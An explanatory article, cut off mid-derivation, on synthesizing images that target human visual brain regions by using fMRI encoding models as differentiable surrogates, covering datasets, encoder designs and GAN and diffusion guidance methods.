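# Synthesizing images that target human brain regions, with fMRI encoding models as differentiable surrogates

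## Why can nobody compute the gradients of human vision, and what could stand in for them?

Region-targeted image synthesis makes pictures that should activate a chosen part of a person's visual cortex. Researchers first record volunteers' brain responses to photographs with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They then fit an encoding model, a neural network that predicts the response to any image, and use it to steer an image generator toward pictures with a high predicted response in one region, such as a region that responds to faces. The approach grew out of work on animals. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, cite as a forerunner a 2019 experiment in which Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used synthesized images to drive neurons in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex. Versions for the human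 brain followed within a few years.

Neuroscientists want these images because they show what a brain region responds to most strongly. The same technique bears on a computer security question, which is whether someone could optimize an image against a human the way attackers already optimize images against image classifiers. That kind of optimization uses gradients, which can be computed for an encoding model but not for a living brain.

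### Gradient attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes a grid of pixel values (150,528 numbers for a 224-by-224-pixel color image) and outputs a score for each of its categories. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a photograph of a cat as "dog".

The attacker starts by choosing the score to raise, here the one for "dog". Next comes the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, which is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving how fast the score would climb if one pixel value went up a little. Then the attacker changes all the pixels by a small amount in the direction that the gradient gives. With x for the image, s for the score and η for a small step size, the update is

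x_new = x + η ∇s(x)

and the attacker repeats it from the new image until the label flips. Most attackers also set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow. A common measure of the change is the L2 distance: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the attacker pulls it back to the edge. The finished picture is an adversarial example, and to a human eye it usually still looks like a cat.

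Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes all 150,528 numbers in the gradient in one backward pass through the layers. But it needs every weight in the network, which an attacker may not have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and typically has query access, meaning that they can submit images and read the answers. If the answers are scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images. If the answers are only labels, they can still search along the boundary between two categories. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

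An attacker can also train or borrow a different model, the surrogate, run a white-box attack on it, and then show the resulting image to the target. If the image has the intended effect on the target, the attack has transferred. Attacks often transfer between classifiers, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

### What a scanner can read from a brain

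White-box access to a person's visual system would require knowing its wiring and the strength of each connection. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, puts the number of connections in the cortex alone at about 10 trillion, and nobody can measure their strengths in a living human. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, observed that the usual gradient methods for making adversarial images do not seem applicable to humans for this reason. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, likewise write that they cannot perform white-box attacks on the human visual system.

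Experimenters do have query access to human vision. They can show a person an image and ask what it is, but this yields one label every few seconds, and the person gets tired. They can also put the person in a scanner and measure the brain's response.

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become active, the vessels around them respond within about two seconds by delivering more oxygen than the tissue uses. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* that blood flow rises by 30 to 50 percent and oxygen consumption by only 10 to 15 percent. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, so the surplus slightly brightens the image. This brightening is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent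 (BOLD) signal. It peaks 4 to 6 seconds after the neural activity, takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, and is typically a change of 0.6 to 0.8 percent. Breathing, heartbeat and tiny head movements also cause fluctuations, which analysts can only partly remove.

The scanner also averages over space. It measures voxels, small blocks of tissue often about 2 millimeters on a side, and each can contain a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* One number therefore combines neurons with quite different preferences, and that number is not a count of nerve impulses. Logothetis describes experiments in which the blood response stayed at full strength even though the neurons had stopped firing. He warns that excitation and inhibition can look alike in the signal, as can input from the eyes and feedback from elsewhere in the brain.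 The signal's link to oxygen use is also debated. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported voxels where the two move in opposite directions, though their estimates of oxygen use are noisy and other researchers dispute how common such voxels are.

The simplest way for a query attack to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the response changes. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues showed each image for 300 milliseconds, left at least 3.7 seconds before the next one, and repeated every image at least 20 times per person to get a reliable response. At that pace, showing 150,528 images, each with one pixel value changed, would take more than 3,300 hours in the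 scanner for a single step of the attack. Even then, the effect of changing one pixel value would be too small to detect above the noise.

More efficient query methods would greatly reduce the scanning time. Showing 1,000 images 20 times each would take about 22 hours, which is long but not unreasonable, since Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned each of their four participants for about 10 hours. However, the figure of 1,000 queries comes from attacks on classifiers, which normally return the same output each time they are given the same image. Closed-loop searches, in which an algorithm generates new images from those that drove the strongest responses, do work with recorded neurons, but Shinkle and Lescroart say a main drawback is that they require extensive repeated measurements.

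### Face, place and body areas

Most work on region-targeted images focuses on a few well-known regions of the visual cortex. The fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA) respond most to faces, the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to places, and the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies. Their locations vary slightly between people, so researchers locate them in each person with a short separate scan called a functional localizer.

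In the localizer used by Ratan Murty and colleagues, participants watched 18-second blocks of video clips, each block showing only faces, only bodies, only scenes, only objects or only scrambled objects. A statistical test then identified the voxels that responded more to one kind of block than to another. Laboratories use different comparisons. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* defines the FFA by comparing faces with household objects, whereas *An empirical investigation of the benefit of increasing the temporal resolution* compares faces with houses. In the latter study, researchers found the PPA and EBA on both sides of the brain in all 17 participants, the FFA in 16 and the OFA in 14. Which voxels count as the FFA therefore depends on the person, the test and the threshold.

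The word "selective" has two meanings in this literature. The usual test, as *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes it, is whether a region responds more strongly to the target category than to the average of other categories. Ratan Murty and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires the images that evoke the highest responses to belong to the category. They showed that passing the first test does not guarantee passing the second. In an artificial network, they picked out units that preferred faces on the localizer clips, then searched for the images with the highest predicted response in those units. Of the top images, 85 percent were not faces. Neither definition requires a region to respond only to the target category, and the FFA does respond, more weakly, to many things that are not faces.

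### The encoding model as a stand-in

An encoding model is a function from images to brain responses. Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, write it as a map M that takes an image x and returns a list of N numbers, one predicted response per voxel. The usual recipe puts a simple fitted layer on top of a network that has already learned to process images. To target the FFA, one averages the predictions over the set S of voxels that the localizer assigned to it:

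r(x) = (1/|S|) Σ M(x)_i, summed over the voxels i in S

Every operation in M is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient ∇r(x), the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises the predicted FFA response. The rest of the procedure is the same as in the classifier attack, except that the score is the predicted FFA response. Shinkle and Lescroart start from random noise and take 2,500 steps along the gradient. Luo and colleagues instead use the gradient to guide a diffusion model, which keeps the result looking like a photograph.

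In security terms, the encoding model is a surrogate, and the photographs shown in the scanner were the queries. The Natural Scenes Dataset, on which Luo and colleagues trained their models, contains responses from eight people, four of whom saw 10,000 photographs three times each. Anyone with the data can fit a model and compute as many gradients as they like without further scanning.

But these gradients belong to the model, and they may differ from the brain's. Researchers check an encoding model by comparing its predictions with measured responses to photographs it did not see in training, which tests the function's values at those photographs but not its gradients. Two functions can agree closely on every photograph in a dataset and still have different gradients at each one. Ratan Murty and colleagues acknowledge that the networks inside their models are open to adversarial attack,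 so an image might raise the predicted response by exploiting a quirk of the network that no brain shares. The models are also simpler than the brain. *StimFlow* (2026) points out that standard encoders give one fixed response per image, while a real brain's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next.

Surrogates for human vision can work without brain data. Elsayed and colleagues used ten ordinary image classifiers together to make images that influenced the choices of people who saw them for about 63 milliseconds. Gaziv and colleagues used robustified classifiers, which are trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small changes to an image affect their output less. Small perturbations computed on these classifiers changed what people reported seeing, while perturbations from ordinary classifiers barely did, so the choice of network matters a lot. An encoding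 model also makes it possible to target a particular brain region.

### Probe or attack

Neuroscientists can use region-targeted images to look for counterexamples to claims about what a brain region prefers. Nobody can scan a person looking at every possible picture, so the claim that the FFA prefers faces always rests on a small sample. Ratan Murty and colleagues ran about 3.5 million photographs through their models and synthesized further images, looking for any non-face whose predicted FFA response was among the highest. They found none, but would have tested such an image in the scanner. Luo and colleagues value region-targeted images for exploration, since hand-picked stimuli can only reveal preferences that somebody thought to look for.

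An attack has a different standard of success from a probe. Elsayed and colleagues quote the usual definition of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and ask whether such inputs can also cause humans to make mistakes. A synthesized face that excites the FFA doesn't meet this standard, because the viewer correctly sees a face, and any photo of a face would excite the FFA too. An attacker would need an image that makes the viewer see or do something that its visible content doesn't explain, perhaps through changes too small to notice. An attack may depend on the image being hard to interpret, which would make the image less useful as a probe.

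### Synthesis is not reconstruction

Region-targeted synthesis runs in the opposite direction from image reconstruction, the "mind-reading" work in which a computer recreates the picture a person is looking at. The two are easily confused because both use fMRI recordings and diffusion models to produce images. Reconstruction starts from a brain response and works back to the image that caused it. In the current method, as *StimFlow* describes it, software translates the fMRI data into the internal code of CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and an image generator turns that code into a picture. The correct answer is the image the person saw.

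Synthesis starts from a desired response, such as high activity in the PPA, and searches for an image that produces it. The image is new, so there is no original to compare it with, and the only real test is to show it to someone and measure their response. Synthesis raises questions about influence, whereas the concern with reconstruction is privacy. Reconstruction also needs the person in the scanner at the time, but once the model exists, synthesis can target someone without scanning them.

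### What an attack would have to achieve

A region-targeted image works as an attack on a person only if four steps succeed, and each step can fail even when the earlier ones have succeeded.

1. The predicted response rises. This is the easy part, since it is the quantity that the optimizer pushes up.
2. The measured response rises when a real person views the image.
3. The percept changes, meaning that the person sees something different from what they would otherwise have seen. A higher regional average does not settle this, because the brain carries information in the pattern of activity across neurons, and many patterns have the same average.
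4. Behavior changes: the person gives a different answer, or makes a different choice.

Different experiments test different parts of this chain. Shinkle and Lescroart tested the step from the first link to the second by showing their images to people in a scanner. Elsayed and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues tested how images made with a surrogate affected the categories people reported, without recording brain responses. The step from the second link to the others is the hardest to test with fMRI alone, because a region can respond to an image without the rest of the brain using that response. Ratan Murty and colleagues write that only causal interventions on the brain can determine which of the information in a region guides behavior.

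## How is a network trained to predict a person's fMRI responses?

To fit an encoding model, researchers need thousands of images paired with one person's brain responses to them. Many use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Allen, St-Yves and colleagues introduced in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Allen and colleagues screened 14 volunteers and kept the eight with the best data. Each spent 30 to 40 sessions over a year in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary hospital scanner and gives a clearer signal. They each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 color photographs of everyday scenes, seeing each photograph up to three times, and pressed a button to report whether they had seen it before. About 1,000 of the photographs were meant to be shown to everyone, and the rest differed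 from person to person. Only four people completed all 40 sessions, and many modeling papers report results for those four alone. Since the screening favored people who lay still and did well on the tasks, the data are probably cleaner than a random volunteer's.

A new trial began every 4 seconds, long before the slow blood response to the previous photograph had faded, so the raw recording mixes the responses to several photographs. Allen and colleagues separated them with a general linear model, which treats a voxel's signal as a sum of curves of the same shape, one per trial, each scaled by an unknown amount. Each fitted scale is called a beta, and an encoding model has to predict these betas. To reduce noise, the researchers chose the best of 20 curve shapes for each voxel and removed fluctuations shared with voxels that do not respond to the pictures.

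Luo and colleagues averaged the betas over the repeats of each photograph. They trained a separate model for each person on about 9,000 photographs and tested it on the roughly 1,000 shared ones. The data came from the *Natural Scenes Dataset*, which the Registry of Open Data on AWS lists among its public datasets. Other datasets have more people and fewer pictures per person. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, divided 57,120 images among 30 participants.

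### Why most of the network stays frozen

A vision network can have many millions of weights, and 9,000 noisy examples are very few for setting them all. Researchers usually take a network already trained on a large image collection and freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged. They run every photograph through the frozen network, record the activity of its internal units (the features), and fit only a readout that turns features into voxel responses.

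The alternative is to train the whole network from random weights, which can work with a dataset as large as NSD. Allen and colleagues trained a network called GNet this way on responses in the early and intermediate visual areas. It did poorly with a few thousand trials, but with one person's full data it roughly matched a model built on AlexNet, a well-known object-recognition network, and with several people's data it did slightly better. Shinkle and Lescroart call training from scratch infeasible given how much fMRI data anyone can reasonably collect, which is too strong for NSD but fair for their own training set of two hours of movie clips.

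*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) did the same for four higher regions, including the FFA and EBA. The networks predicted responses about as well as a comparable network pretrained on a million labeled images. They received no category labels, but units in the FFA network came to respond to heads, and units in the EBA network to people.

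So researchers can now train a decent model of a brain region on brain data alone. Freezing the vision network remains popular because it takes less computation, usually doesn't reduce accuracy, and lets researchers swap in a better network whenever one appears.

### Fitting the readout

Most readouts are linear. For each voxel, the model multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. Let X be a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per feature, and y the list of measured responses. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

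‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is essential when there are more features than examples. Shinkle and Lescroart took features from 21 layers of Inception V3, another object-recognition network. Those layers output millions of numbers per movie frame, which the authors pooled down to about 78,000. Two hours of clips, averaged over 2-second windows, give only 3,600 rows. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit such data perfectly, noise included. If α is too large, on the other hand, the model predicts nearly the same response to everything. They tried 15 values between 1 and 10 billion for each voxel and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fit.

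The ridge solution is always a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the feature patterns of the training stimuli. Because 3,600 patterns cannot span a space of 78,000 dimensions, the fitted weights are zero along more than 74,000 dimensions. If image synthesis changes the features only along those dimensions, the model predicts no change in response, but the training data don't show whether the brain's response would change.

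### From pooling fields to transformers

Designs differ mainly in how they handle position. A convolutional network such as AlexNet produces feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly each feature appears at each place in the image. A voxel in early visual cortex responds to only a small part of the visual field. The feature-weighted receptive field model therefore gives each voxel a Gaussian pooling field g, a soft-edged circular window with its own center and width. It averages each feature map f_k under that window and fits a linear readout, often by ridge regression, to the averages:

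predicted response = Σ_k w_k Σ_(u,v) g(u,v) f_k(u,v) + b

This needs far fewer weights than a readout with a separate weight for every feature at every position. In *BOLDreams*, Hussain and Uludag (2025) fitted several such models to NSD, varying the pretrained network, whether it stayed frozen, and the width of the readout.

Luo and colleagues wanted only the higher visual areas, so their system, BrainDiVE, drops the maps altogether. It uses CLIP, the network that relates images to text, to summarize the whole picture as a single list of numbers z. The predicted responses are

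B = W z/‖z‖ + b

where W has one row of weights per voxel, b is a list of constants, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. Luo and colleagues report that dividing by the length makes the gradients more stable. It also puts a ceiling on the prediction: for voxel i it can never exceed ‖w_i‖ + b_i, where w_i is that voxel's row of W. An optimizer can change the direction of z, but it gains nothing by making z longer.

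A fixed window works poorly for the FFA because a face can appear anywhere in the image, and a whole-image summary may lose a small face among everything else. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte, 2025) instead uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers select information according to its content. A frozen network, DINOv2, first divides the image into a 31 by 31 grid of patches and computes a list of features for each. Every brain region has a learned query, a list of numbers that the model compares with each patch's features to get a relevance score. The model averages the patches' features, weighted by these scores, and a linear layer converts the average into predicted responses at each point in the region. The FFA's query can learn to give high scores to patches containing faces, wherever they are.

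Adeli and colleagues compared several readouts on the same frozen features. Each score below is the share of the predictable variance that a model explained, averaged over the four people who finished NSD.

| Readout | Share explained | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from a whole-image summary | 0.38 | 22 million |
| Linear, after compressing the features | 0.45 | 22 million |
| Fixed spatial window per region | 0.45 | 23 million |
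| Ridge regression on all features | 0.49 | 900 million |
| Attention, one query per region | 0.54 | 28 million |

Attention's advantage over ridge regression came from the category-selective areas. The whole-image summary's poor score is weaker evidence against BrainDiVE than it looks, because the comparison includes early visual cortex, where position matters most and which BrainDiVE does not model. More data would probably help, since doubling the first participant's training set from 4,400 to 8,800 images still raised the attention model's score from 0.56 to 0.60. The study's code is public, as is the code from Luo and colleagues and from Shinkle and Lescroart.

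### What the brain data contribute

When the vision network is frozen, only the readout weights are learned from brain data. BrainDiVE took a CLIP network already trained on about two billion captioned images and fitted W and b to a person's fMRI responses to 9,000 photographs.

The gradient makes the division of labor explicit. Let f(x) be the frozen features of image x, and let w̄ and b̄ be the readout weights and constants averaged over the target region's voxels. For a linear readout,

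r(x) = w̄ · f(x) + b̄

∇r(x) = J(x)ᵀ w̄

where J(x) is a matrix giving how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The brain data set w̄, which determines how much each feature counts. They have no influence on J(x), which comes entirely from a network trained on other things. If a tiny change to the pixels moves the features toward those of a face, the predicted FFA response will rise, whether or not a real FFA would respond. An attention readout is more flexible, but its gradient still has to pass through J(x).

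Networks trained from scratch avoid this problem, since brain data shape all their layers. But two networks can both predict responses well and still represent images differently. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained one network to predict areas V1 to V4 jointly and another with a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the responses well, but only the joint network developed the step-by-step hierarchy that textbooks attribute to the visual system. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2025) extends NSD to images unlike those in its main experiment, which provides a harder test than more photographs would.

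### The noise ceiling

No model can predict a voxel perfectly, because the same photograph evokes a somewhat different measurement each time. The noise ceiling is the largest share of a voxel's variance that any model could explain from the image alone. Allen and colleagues define it as

NC = 100 × σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/n)

Here σ_s² is the variance in the response due to differences between images, σ_n² is the variance between repeated viewings of the same image, and n is the number of viewings averaged together. They first scale each voxel's responses to a total variance of 1, then estimate σ_n² from the repeated viewings, so σ_s² is 1 − σ_n².

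With three viewings, the ceiling for a typical NSD voxel in visual cortex is 36 percent, so a perfect model would reach a correlation of √0.36 = 0.60 with the measurements. For a single viewing (n = 1), the same formula gives about 16 percent, or a correlation of 0.40, so the same model will score lower on single viewings than on averages. The formula also treats anything that varies between viewings as noise, including attention and memory, although some of that variation is real brain activity.

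Papers report accuracy in at least three ways, which are easy to mix up. Suppose a model reaches a correlation of 0.45 where the ceiling is 0.60. One paper may report the plain correlation, 0.45, as *NeuroVolve* (2025) does. Another may divide the correlation by the ceiling and report 75 percent. Adeli and colleagues divide the squared correlation by the squared ceiling, which here would give 56 percent.

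### Accuracy by region

Khosla and Wehbe's networks reached roughly 61 to 70 percent of the ceiling correlation in the FFA, the EBA, the visual word form area (which responds to written words) and the retrosplenial cortex (which responds to places). Individual voxels varied more, and the middle half of them fell between 52 and 77 percent. Much of the difference in raw accuracy between voxels followed differences in signal quality.

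Ruolin Wang and colleagues presented the broadest comparison, which tested 126 encoding models on eight fMRI datasets, at the Vision Sciences Society session *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026). The EBA was harder to predict than the FFA or PPA. Models fitted to rich collections of natural images such as NSD generalized better than those fitted to smaller datasets, but they did not predict responses to synthetic images or video. The models that predicted best often failed to reproduce the results of earlier experiments on the same regions, so accurately predicting responses to photographs is weak evidence that a model has captured how a region works.

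*StimFlow* reports performance at about 72 to 80 percent of the ceiling, with no part of visual cortex predicted markedly worse than the rest. Its model combines DINOv2 features, which did better in early and middle areas, with CLIP features, which did better in higher ones. On single viewings, its average correlation is 0.371, a modest gain over the 0.334 from linear regression, which is a much simpler model.

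The same paper shows how much a poor metric can inflate a model's apparent accuracy. The reported correlation for SynBrain, an earlier system, was 0.687, computed across voxels for each image without subtracting each voxel's average response. A model that outputs those averages for every image scores 0.83 on this measure. SynBrain scores 0.340 under the standard procedure.

### Can a model reproduce variation between viewings?

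*StimFlow* is a generative encoder, meaning that it produces a different response each time it runs on the same image. It starts with a random number for every voxel and moves the whole list toward a plausible response in 50 small steps. During training, the authors mix random noise x₀ with a measured response v,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t v

and train a network to predict the direction v − x₀ from the mixture, the time t and the image's features.

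The generative method does not yet capture the variation between viewings that an ordinary encoder leaves out, though in principle it could. Averaging five outputs improves every accuracy measure, and the authors conclude that the differences between outputs are estimation noise rather than meaningful neural signal. The method also accounts for less than half of the gain over linear regression, since the same network trained to give one fixed answer reaches 0.355. The authors say they have released code, including the script for the SynBrain comparison.

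### TRIBE v2 and simulated localizers

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which a team at Meta released in May 2026. The model predicts responses across the whole brain to video, sound and language. The team reports using over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but the main training set was about 450 hours from 25 of them. The team used data from the other 695 to test the model and fine-tune it to individuals. The data did not include NSD.

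The model follows the usual design on a larger scale. Three frozen networks extract features from the video, audio and transcript. A transformer trained on the brain data combines these features over 100-second windows, and a final layer with separate weights for each person outputs the predicted responses. In a tenth of the training examples, a single layer shared by everyone replaced the person-specific one, so the model can also predict an average response for people it was not trained on.

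The model was then used to run localizer experiments without a scanner. It was given pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, each shown for 1 second every 8 seconds, and the standard statistics were applied to the predicted signals. The predicted response peaked after 5 seconds, as a real one would. The resulting maps showed the FFA, PPA, EBA and visual word form area in roughly the right places, and they correlated significantly with maps from real participants in a separate dataset.

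This is impressive for a model trained on movies and stories, but a localizer is a coarse test. Ratan Murty and colleagues found that artificial units can pass one without being selective in the stricter sense. TRIBE v2 also averages its video features over all positions in the frame, which its developers expect to hurt its predictions in early visual areas. The code, trained weights and an online demo are public.

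### A library of ready-made encoders

Researchers can use a pretrained encoding model from BERG (Brain Encoding Response Generator) instead of fitting their own. This open library covers several species, recording methods, datasets and brain areas. After installing its Python package, a user can choose a model and a participant and predict responses to any set of images in a few lines of code. At the Vision Sciences Society session, Alessandro Gifford and colleagues reported that the predictions reproduce known features of the visual system, including its map of the visual field and its category-selective regions. One model, *fmri mosaic CNN8 multihead subAll verticesVisual*, predicts responses for participants from several datasets and includes separate noise ceilings for artificial images such as gratings and simple shapes.

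The Registry of Open Data on AWS hosts the *Brain Encoding Response Generator (BERG)* under a license that allows noncommercial use. The documentation's introductory example takes images as integer arrays and returns predictions, which is enough to score and rank images. A user who needs gradients has to work with the underlying pretrained network.

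## How does a predicted brain response become an image?

An encoding model can predict a response, r, to any grid of pixels, even one that shows nothing recognizable. If an optimizer changes the pixels freely to raise r, the image tends to look unnatural, as Luo and colleagues note of early work with mice, macaques and humans. A synthesis method must therefore raise r while keeping the image recognizable. The methods differ mainly in what the optimizer can change: the pixels, the input code of a generator, the steps of a diffusion model, or an embedding, which is the list of numbers that a network such as CLIP uses to summarize an image.

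### Changing the pixels

Shinkle and Lescroart use activation maximization, a technique for seeing what a unit inside an artificial network responds to. They attach the fitted readout to the end of Inception V3 as one more layer, so that a voxel or a brain region becomes just another unit. Then they repeat this loop 2,500 times:

1. Convert a set of Fourier coefficients into a picture. Each coefficient sets the strength and position of one wave pattern that spans the whole image.
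2. Shift and crop the picture at random, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, rescale it by up to 5 percent, and shrink it to the 299-by-299 pixels that Inception V3 accepts.
3. Run the network and compute the target's score.
4. Backpropagate the score to the coefficients and change them slightly in the direction that raises it.

The first two steps keep the picture legible. Optimizing Fourier coefficients favors smooth patterns, whereas optimizing individual pixels can raise the score with fine speckle. The random shifts and rotations penalize patterns that raise the score only when they line up exactly with the network's input grid. Neither step contains any information about what photographs look like, so any eyes or buildings in the result must come from Inception V3's features and the weights on them.

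The starting image is nearly blank. The paper's main text describes it as random noise, but the supplement specifies uniform gray when the target is a brain region and black with a little noise when it is a single voxel, which made the emerging content easier to tell from the background. The method sets no limit on how much the image can change, because there is no original photograph to stay close to.

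The score in step 3 is not quite the predicted response. Regions of visual cortex share many preferences, so an image with a very high predicted FFA response might also have a high predicted response in other regions. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore standardize each region's readout weights to get a list v, subtract the average v̄ over their five target regions, and rescale the difference to length 1:

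score = (v − v̄) · f(x) / ‖v − v̄‖

Here f(x) is the list of features that Inception V3 computes for image x. A feature with the same weight for all five regions cancels out. The drawback is that the method may miss an image with a higher predicted FFA response, because it selects the image that most favors the FFA over the other four regions.

Khosla and Wehbe also optimize from noise, for one voxel at a time, but they impose no naturalness constraint, so the resulting images can look unlike any photograph. This could reveal voxel preferences outside the range of natural images, but it also lets the optimizer exploit any flaw in the model.

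### Searching a generator's codes

Most later methods use a pretrained generator to make images look natural. The idea comes from work on artificial networks by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They maximized r(G(c)) by optimizing the code c that a generator G turns into an image, rather than the image itself. This limits the search to images the generator can produce. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real images, because a generator can produce nonsense from an unusual code. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a high score doesn't guarantee a sensible image.

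To synthesize images for brain regions, researchers first used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. BigGAN's generator takes two inputs. A class vector picks one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and a noise vector determines everything else, such as pose and background. A gradient can adjust the noise vector smoothly. The class vector is harder to adjust this way because it normally consists of a single 1 and 999 zeros, and small changes cannot switch it from one category to another.

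Ratan Murty and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the optimizer change the class vector and the noise vector together, for 30,000 steps per image. The class vector starts with a tiny, nearly equal weight on every category, and the search can blend categories or move from one to another. The whole chain, from BigGAN through the ResNet-50 vision network to the predicted response, is differentiable.

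Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroGen*, kept the categories separate and searched in two stages. They first generated 100 images for each of the 1,000 categories, averaged the predicted response within each category, and kept the 10 best categories. For each of those they took 10 random noise vectors n and improved them by backpropagation, maximizing

r(G(c, n)) − λ‖n‖, with λ = 0.001

The penalty discourages extreme noise vectors. They kept the best image in each category from the resulting 100. They also set BigGAN's truncation threshold to 0.4, so the generator redraws any initial noise value beyond that limit. A low threshold gives cleaner pictures but less variety.

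Choosing the categories first guarantees some diversity in the final ten pictures. But it excludes any category with a low average, even if one unusual member would have scored highest. The list of categories also limits what the search can find. ImageNet has no category for human faces, so for one part of the FFA the top categories included groom, mortarboard, shower cap and bow tie, whose pictures usually show a face, along with several breeds of dog. Luo and colleagues object that ImageNet limits both GAN methods in this way, because it consists mainly of pictures of single objects.

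*NeuroGen* introduced objectives that involve two regions. The optimizer maximizes the sum of their predicted responses to activate both, or the difference to activate one and suppress the other. The same team later used NeuroGen to make images with a predicted response close to average, by minimizing the absolute value of r. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) showed these images to people in a scanner as a baseline for the maximizing images.

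### Ranking real photographs

A simpler way to guarantee natural images is to rank real photographs by the response the encoding model predicts. Ratan Murty and colleagues ranked about 3.5 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of scenes called Places2, and a collection of about 600,000 faces called VGGFace2. The 5,000 pictures with the highest predicted response in each region all clearly belonged to the expected category: faces for the FFA, bodies for the EBA and places for the PPA. They also sampled 200 pictures from the top 100,000 for each region, and these fit the same pattern.

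Faces filled the top of the FFA list, which is not very surprising because the pool included 600,000 face photographs. The researchers therefore removed the face and scene collections and ranked the remaining images. The FFA model's top 5,000 still all contained faces, and the PPA model's top 5,000 all contained places. This makes the result considerably stronger, though the responses are still predictions.

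Ranking uses only the model's outputs, so errors in its gradients don't affect the result. But ranking can only select pictures already in the pool, so the researchers also used BigGAN.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in stages. In training, one mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

and trains a network to estimate the noise from the mixture. When a_t is near 0 the mixture is almost pure noise, and when a_t is near 1 it is almost clean. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder D turns into pixels at the end.

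One could imagine training a diffusion model to accept brain responses as an input, in the way that many models accept text. Luo and colleagues decided against this. To request a high FFA response from such a model, a user would also have to supply plausible responses for all the other voxels, and nobody knows what those should be when the FFA is at its maximum. BrainDiVE leaves the diffusion model unchanged and uses guidance instead. At each step it alters the model's noise estimate ε_t:

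ε′_t = ε_t − √(1 − a_t) · ∇[ (γ/|S|) Σ M(D(x′_t))_i ], summed over the voxels i in S

Inside the brackets, the decoder turns a latent x′_t into a picture, the encoding model M predicts the response of every voxel, and the sum averages these predictions over the target voxels S. The number γ sets the strength of the guidance. The gradient with respect to the current latent x_t gives the change in x_t that most quickly raises the predicted response.

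The minus sign can look wrong at first, since the aim is to increase the response. But the model removes whatever it estimates to be noise, so anything subtracted from that estimate stays in the picture. If one works out the effect on the model's estimate of the clean latent, guidance shifts it by

γ · (1 − a_t)/√a_t · ∇r

where r is the average predicted response. The multiplier (1 − a_t)/√a_t is about 0.71 when a_t is 0.5 and only 0.11 when a_t is 0.9. For a gradient of a given size, then, the encoding model has more influence early on, while the overall content of the picture is still open, and hardly any over the final details.

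### Why the gradient uses an estimate of the clean image

The encoding model learned from photographs, and at the early steps x_t is mostly noise. Luo and colleagues found that guidance converged poorly when they applied the encoder to x_t directly, which they attribute to x_t lying outside the distribution of natural images. They therefore use the current noise estimate to jump ahead to a guess at the finished latent:

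x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_t)/√a_t

They then blend this guess with the current latent to get the x′_t in the guidance equation:

x′_t = √(1 − a_t) · x̂₀ + (1 − √(1 − a_t)) · x_t

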